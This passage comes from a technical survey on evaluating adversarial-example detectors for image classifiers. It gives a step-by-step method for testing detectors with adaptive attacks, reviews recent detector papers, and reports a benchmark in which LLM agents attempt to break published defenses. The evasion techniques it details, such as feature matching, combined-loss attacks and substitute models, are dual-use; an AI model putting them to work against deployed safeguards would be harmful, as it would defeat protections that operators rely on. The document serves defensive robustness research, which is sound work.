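Each of the first two terms is a lower bound on one mismatch minus an upper bound on the other. If both are negative, $\tau$ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. Kaul and colleagues argue that $\tau$ grows with the square of the perturbation size $\varepsilon$, but their own explicit bound behaves differently. For a perturbation that changes the label, it is

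$$\text{squared mismatch} \ge 2\theta(1-\theta)\,\big(\Delta - 2(s+1) - w\big)_+^2,$$

where the subscript means that a negative bracket counts as zero. Here $\Delta$ is the gap in distance between the clean image's inner and outer neighbours in feature space, $\theta$ is the share of outer neighbours, and $w$ is the width of the neighbourhood in the rounded space. The term $s$ is the furthest the perturbation could shift those distances, and it grows with $\varepsilon$.

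A larger perturbation therefore makes the bound weaker. With $\Delta = 10$, $w = 2$ and $\theta = 0.5$, the bound is 18 when $s = 0$, 8 when $s = 1$ and zero when $s = 3$. This is because a limit on how far an attack can move the features does not imply that it must move them at all.

The bound is also too small to prove that adversarial and clean mismatches fall in separate ranges. It is at most $\Delta^2/2$, while the paper's upper bound on the squared mismatch of a clean image is at least $2R^2$. Here $R$ is the paper's limit on the distance to the furthest neighbour, and $\Delta$ can't be larger than $R$. In the example, the adversarial bound is at most 50 and the clean bound is at least 200. Kaul and colleagues measure a wide gap in their experiments, but that is evidence only about the attacks they ran.

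They also tested the detector against attacks designed for it, which reduced its detection rate to between 84% and 90% on CIFAR-10 and two data sets of small greyscale images. They call these attacks white-box, but in the terms used here they are limited-knowledge attacks, because the attacker did not know the secret bits and had to optimize over a guess at their distribution. A secret key is a legitimate part of a defense if the defender can keep it secret, but the test can't show how much of the protection depends on the key.

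The key may matter less than it seems, because an attacker could probably estimate the neighbours in the rounded space quite well without it. At the finer scale of 10,000 that the paper uses in several examples, consecutive primes are at most 36 apart, so a secret bit changes a pixel value by no more than 0.0036, which is less than one step on the usual 256-level scale. Across a whole CIFAR-10 image, guessing every bit wrong moves the rounded image by an L2 distance of at most 0.2.

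Feature matching may be an easier way to attack this detector, because it doesn't need the secret bits. Kaul and colleagues describe clean images as having neighbours mostly of one class in feature space and of nearly every class in the rounded space. If an attacker altered a picture of a cat until its features lay among those of ordinary dogs, it would show much the same difference between the two spaces as a clean picture of a dog.

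## How to test a distance-based detector

Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to show that a defense fails, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. No finite set of experiments can show that, so the most a tester can do is have a capable attacker try hard to break the detector, and report enough detail for readers to judge how hard the attacker tried. The steps below are ordered roughly by how much work they take, so that testing can stop once a detector fails.

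### Step 1: State the threat model

The tester first writes down what the attacker wants (any wrong label or a particular one), how much distortion they may use and in which norm, what they know, and whether they can submit inputs and see whether the detector flags them. The tester also records the false-positive rate the defender will tolerate, since any detector can catch more attacks if it is allowed to reject more clean images.

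Without these details, nobody can tell whether a later attack refutes the claim. Athalye and colleagues attacked each defense within the limits its designers had set. They note that invisible changes that exceed those limits are often easy to find, but an attack using them would not have shown that the original evaluation was wrong.

Some evaluations of random defenses gave the attacker the distribution of the random draws but not the draws themselves. A secret key, by contrast, stays the same from one input to the next, so an attacker may be able to learn about it over many queries. The threat model should state which kind of secret the detector relies on.

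### Step 2: Set the threshold on held-out clean data

A threshold set on the images used to fit the detector is too strict for new images, so a weak detector can look robust. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, one Mahalanobis detector, which used a separate covariance matrix for each class, looked robust because of this error. Its true false-positive rate was 77%. With thresholds set on held-out data, the same adaptive attack evaded every Mahalanobis detector that Borji tried, including this one.

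A simple calculation shows why separate covariance matrices are risky. Suppose that a class's features follow a Gaussian exactly, with $d$ features and $n$ images for the fit. The squared distance averages about $d$ over the fitted images, but over new images from the same class it averages about

$$d\cdot\frac{n}{n-d-2}.$$

With 512 features and 5,000 images, the average score is 512 for the fitted images and 571 for new ones. Only 5% of the fitted images score above about 563, so a threshold there would reject more than half of new clean images. If all ten classes share one covariance matrix, the fit can use 50,000 images. The average for new images then falls to 517, and the false-positive rate is about 7%. These figures assume Gaussian features, and real features aren't Gaussian. The gap can be wider in practice because the network has usually also trained on the fitted images.

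The safest arrangement uses three separate sets of clean images: one to fit the detector, one to choose the threshold and one to measure the false-positive rate. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, and preferably the whole curve. Accuracy alone is not enough because, as they observe, a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never rejects a clean image, or useless if it rejects many.

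### Step 3: Run strong oblivious attacks

Many detectors fail even against attacks that don't take them into account. Of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested, six were significantly less effective against such attacks than their designers had believed.

Detection rates depend heavily on the attack. On MNIST, the dropout detector caught 96% of examples from the fast gradient sign method and the saliency-map attack, with fewer than 1% false positives, but only 75% from the Carlini–Wagner attack. The tester should therefore use strong iterative attacks and vary the confidence of the examples they produce. The LID detector missed almost all high-confidence examples, while detectors that add noise are least effective against examples that stay misclassified when noise is added.

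A second data set is also worth trying at this stage. Carlini and Wagner found that detectors previously tested only on MNIST had one of three problems on CIFAR-10: the method could not produce an accurate classifier, the detector failed to detect even fast gradient sign method attacks, or it was weaker under attack than the other detectors.

### Step 4: Attack the score that the deployed detector uses

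The adaptive attack has to target the whole deployed system, including every layer and preprocessing step. The designers' tests of the LID and Mahalanobis detectors both left something out, as earlier sections describe.

Li and Li proposed a very simple defense that replaces each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it before classifying the image. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the network without this blur and then applied it, 80% of their low-confidence adversarial examples lost their wrong label. But averaging is equivalent to adding a convolutional layer, so they put that layer in front of the network and attacked the combined network. The blur then no longer increased the distortion of the adversarial examples.

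If a system combines several detectors, the attack used to test it has to target them all. When Borji added a penalty on the Mahalanobis distance with a weight of 0.03, the Mahalanobis detector caught nothing, but a second detector, which flags low softmax confidence, went from catching none of the images to catching 21%. A defender running both detectors would have caught those images, though an attacker could presumably have added a penalty for the second detector as well.

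The attacker doesn't have to optimize the deployed detector's score directly. If that score has a poor gradient, optimizing a smooth substitute or matching features may work better. But the final count of successful attacks must come from running the real system on the finished images, after rounding their pixel values to the 256 levels an ordinary image file can hold.

### Step 5: Vary the attack

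One adaptive attack with one set of settings is weak evidence of a detector's robustness. In Borji's sweep, a tester who tried only the largest penalty weight would have concluded that evading the detector ruins the attack, but much smaller weights evaded it without weakening the attack. The choice of loss function matters as much as the settings, as Carlini and Wagner's failed first attack on the dropout detector showed.

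The attack should run for enough steps that adding more no longer helps. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, depending on how long each attack took to converge. Different starting points help when a search gets stuck, and they should include an image that already fools the classifier, as in the two-phase attack. The test should also include selective and orthogonal steps, since neither needs a penalty weight.

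The detector counts as failing on an image if any of these attacks gets the image past it. If two attacks each succeed on 180 of 1,000 images, and 100 of those images are the same, the detector has failed on 260 images, or 26%. Reporting the attacks separately would suggest a failure rate of 18%, but an attacker can run both and use whichever works.

### Step 6: Try a limited-knowledge attack

Once a white-box attack has succeeded, attacking through a substitute model measures how much protection secrecy provides. The attacker should train the substitute on separate data similar in size and quality to the defender's.

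To keep the comparison fair, Carlini and Wagner add that if the classifier and detector are separate, the attacker should have full access to the classifier, with only the detector kept secret. If one network does both jobs, hiding the detector also hides the classifier, which makes any attack harder whether or not a detector exists. The attack should then be compared with one on an unprotected classifier that is equally secret.

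### Step 7: Test several norms

A detector may learn to recognize the kind of perturbation its designers used and little else. Athalye and colleagues mention this limit for adversarial training with L-infinity examples, and the 2026 verifier failed in the same way against L2 attacks on CIFAR-10. Testing a detector under a different norm is not very informative unless the perturbation sizes are comparable, so a tester might start with the largest L2 distortion that the L-infinity limit allows and then increase it.

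### Step 8: Plot success against distortion

A result at one distortion limit can mislead. Dense-Layer-Analysis, for example, gave some protection at a tight limit and none at the usual one. A curve of attack success against distortion shows where the protection ends. An attack that minimizes distortion can produce the whole curve in one run, because the tester records the distortion each image needed, whereas PGD needs a separate run for each limit.

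The curve of attack success rate against distortion limit should never fall, since every image allowed at a small limit is also allowed at a larger one. It should eventually reach 100%. Plotting the same curve for the unprotected classifier shows how much extra distortion the detector forces on the attacker, which is the horizontal gap between the two curves.

### Counting the outcomes

Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 images that the classifier labels correctly when clean. Each attacked image falls into one of four cells.

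| | Detector rejects | Detector accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label still correct (failed attack) | 150 | 250 | 400 |
| Label wrong (classifier fooled) | 420 | 180 | 600 |
| Total | 570 | 430 | 1,000 |

If 600 of 1,000 attack images fool the classifier and the detector catches 420 of those 600, its detection rate is 70% and the bypass rate is 30%. But a researcher could also report that the defense "detects" 82% of attacks, because only 180 of the 1,000 got through. That figure counts all 400 images that did not fool the classifier as detections, although the detector accepted 250 of them.

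The error becomes obvious if the attack improves. Suppose a better attack fools the classifier on all 1,000 images and the detector still catches 70% of them. The inflated figure falls from 82% to 70% even though the detector hasn't changed, because the extra 12 points came from the weakness of the first attack.

The share of attacks that the whole system stops is a good measure if it is labeled correctly and reported beside the share that the classifier alone withstands, which was 40% here.

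Failed attacks can also make a detector look worse, because many of them leave an image that resembles a clean one. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) tested a detector for medical images. On chest X-rays, with one network, it caught an average of 99.1% of attacks when they excluded failed attacks and 86.1% when they included them. The failed attacks may not explain the whole gap, because for the second figure they also used a different threshold and included images that the network misclassified without any attack.

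The tester can also use the four cells to improve the attack. Many images in the lower left cell suggest that the penalty on the anomaly score is too weak. Many in the upper right suggest that the penalty is too strong, because the attack is producing images that the detector accepts but the classifier still labels correctly.

### Symptoms of a failed attack

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference whose designers claimed white-box robustness. Seven of them, including the LID detector, seemed robust because their gradients were misleading to the attacker. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Based on this work, Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack isn't working.

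| Symptom | Why it suggests that the attack is failing |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack does better than an iterative one | The iterative attack searches more thoroughly, so it has probably become stuck at a local minimum |
| A black-box attack does better than a white-box one | The white-box attacker knows everything that the black-box attacker knows, and more |
| An attack with no distortion limit succeeds less than 100% of the time | With no limit, no classifier can resist |
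| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss | Gradient descent should find them more easily than 100,000 or more random guesses |
| A larger distortion limit doesn't increase success | Everything within the smaller limit is still available |

For a detector, the third symptom is the easiest to check. The designers' own attacks on the LID and Mahalanobis detectors both showed it.

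In 2022 Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned this kind of diagnosis into six automated checks. Some resemble the symptoms above, such as missing gradients or an attack that fails without a distortion limit. Others concern the search itself. An attack may stop while its loss is still falling, in which case it needs more steps. It may also find a successful image but return the last one, which fails. This second mistake is likely with detectors, because an image that fools the classifier and passes the detector at one step may no longer do both a few steps later. An attack can avoid it by checking both conditions at every step and saving any image that meets them.

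The absence of the five symptoms proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, examined a defense that adds random noise to a network's weights during both training and use. Its designers had found none of the symptoms. Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise, and attacked them with PGD. Then they averaged the gradient over 25 random draws at each step.

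| Distortion limit | Accuracy without noise, PGD | Accuracy with noise, PGD | Accuracy with noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

The noise seemed to make the network more robust, but when the attack used averaged gradients, the noisy network was less robust than the network without noise. The checklist probably didn't reveal this because the noise weakened PGD without stopping it. A weakened attack can still do better than a one-step attack, and can still improve with a larger perturbation limit.

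A symptom from the list by Athalye and colleagues is good evidence that an attack has failed, but finding none is only weak evidence that it has worked. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but Popovic and colleagues found that later papers treated it as a sufficient test. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the list, and caution that it may still miss some cases.

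### What thirteen adaptive tests missed

By 2020, running an adaptive attack had become normal practice. Tramèr and colleagues still broke thirteen defenses whose designers had all attempted one. The designers' attacks usually did not suit the defense, and no single attack would have broken all thirteen.

Several of the failed attacks were more complicated than the ones that worked. Hu and colleagues' four-term loss is one example. Each added term brings another weight to tune and another gradient that may be useless. Tramèr and colleagues preferred to find the part of the defense that stopped ordinary attacks and target it, as they did with the straight-line search and logit matching.

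They also stress that a lower loss must mean that the attack is closer to success. Yin and colleagues' loss did not meet this requirement. A tester can check this by seeing whether images with low losses succeed more often than images with high losses. If they don't, more steps and more random starts won't help.

### What detector papers test in 2026

Judging by the newest detector papers, adaptive attacks are common but often weak. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) adapt a detector trained on one network's hidden features to work on another. They ran four attacks against the classifier and the detector together, on three data sets and three pairs of networks. The table gives the detector's average AUROC against each attack.

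| Attack | Steps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 1 | 83.6% |
| PGD | 20 | 87.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner loss | 40 | 88.5% |
| PGD with scheduled step sizes | 100 | 91.2% |

The one-step attack evaded the detector best, and the attack with the most steps did worst. This looks like the first symptom on Athalye and colleagues' list. One possible cause is the loss, which gives the classifier and the detector equal weight in every experiment. The classification loss can grow indefinitely, while the detector's term can barely improve once the detector classifies the image as clean. A long attack may therefore use its distortion to keep increasing the classification loss.

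There are more innocent explanations. The detector was trained on PGD examples, so it may recognise iterative attacks better. The one-step attack may also have failed more often, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't say whether they excluded failed attacks from the AUROC. Varying the weight would help show which explanation is right.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested only one norm and one distortion limit, and they give no bypass rate. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the detector's accuracy was 70.8%. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the detector could have caught about 47% of attacks with a 5% false positive rate, or about 82% with a 40% false positive rate. They acknowledge that their results cover a fixed set of attacks, and list stronger attacks and other kinds of distortion as future work.

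Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska did not test their detector against an adaptive attack. The detector, which uses the network's output rather than its hidden features, adds random noise to an image and measures how much the prediction changes. They count "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among its strengths because, they argue, an attack that survives noise is difficult to make. But *The Odds are Odd* relied on a similar effect, and an adaptive attack defeated it in 2020.

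The oblivious test was also easy to pass. Each attack stopped as soon as the label changed, which left the image close to the decision boundary, where noise can most easily push it back across. A test with high-confidence examples would have been simple to run and much harder to pass.

*GeoDetect*, the 2026 verifier and the detector with a claimed proof were all tested against attacks designed for them, though in the first and last of these tests the attacker lacked some information about the detector. In all, four of these five papers ran some kind of adaptive attack, but five papers are too few to establish what the field as a whole does.

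### Letting AI agents run the attacks

Most published defenses never face an independent attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) write in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers don't usually consider breaking one defense worth publishing, so attack papers tend to break many at once. Software that could break defenses without help would make independent tests much less work.

*AutoAdvExBench* measures how close language models are to defeating defenses against adversarial images. An agent, meaning a language model that can run code and revise its work, receives a defense's paper and code and must produce adversarial images that defeat it. Scoring needs no human judgment, because the defended model's accuracy on those images shows whether the attack worked.

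The team searched 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 distinct defenses with public code. Most of these still did not run after a few hours of effort, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. The team got code from 46 papers working, which gave 51 implementations, and added 24 simplified versions from a course on evaluating robustness, for a total of 75. Carlini and Wagner had a similar problem in 2017, when they could not get code for seven of the ten detectors they tested, even after asking for it. A designer who wants others to believe a robustness claim should release code that runs.

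The newest results are in the conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (July 2025). The table gives the share of defenses each agent broke.

| Agent | Course exercises | Real research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Ensemble of the strongest agents | 87% | 37% |

The two single agents did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses as the other. Exercises are therefore a poor guide to how well an agent handles real code. Language models have improved considerably since July 2025, so agents today can probably break more.

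The benchmark covers several kinds of defense, and these figures don't separate detectors from the rest. Some of the defenses had published attacks that a model could have seen in training, although in early 2025 giving an agent the attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate. The team also warns against treating one success as a definitive break, because they may have simplified the defense or chosen poor settings for it. An agent's failure is even weaker evidence that a detector is robust, given how many real defenses the agents failed to break.

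### When a weaker attacker is enough

Not every detector has to withstand a white-box attacker. Many real attackers can't see the detector's parameters or decisions. Some people will use a published attack without modifying it, and catching them has some value even if an expert could evade the detector. A detector may also help flag unfamiliar images that no one has tampered with.

These are reasonable uses, but each needs its own evidence. To claim that a detector works against oblivious attackers, the defender needs to test it against the strongest standard attacks, at several levels of confidence, and give a reason to think that attackers won't adapt. That reason becomes weaker once the defender publishes the detector or rejects inputs in a way that attackers notice.

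Keeping the detector's parameters secret did little to protect the density and Mahalanobis detectors. A designer whose claim depends on secrecy should therefore name the secret, explain how it will stay secret, and test attacks built on substitute detectors that differ from the real one in data and architecture. If the attacker can submit inputs and see which ones the system rejects, the test should also include an attack that learns from those results, with a stated number of queries.

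The false-positive rate matters even more when attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is adversarial and the detector catches every one. At a 5% false-positive rate it raises about 50 false alarms for each real attack, and at 1% it still raises about 10. The detector may not be worth running if no one can check that many alarms.
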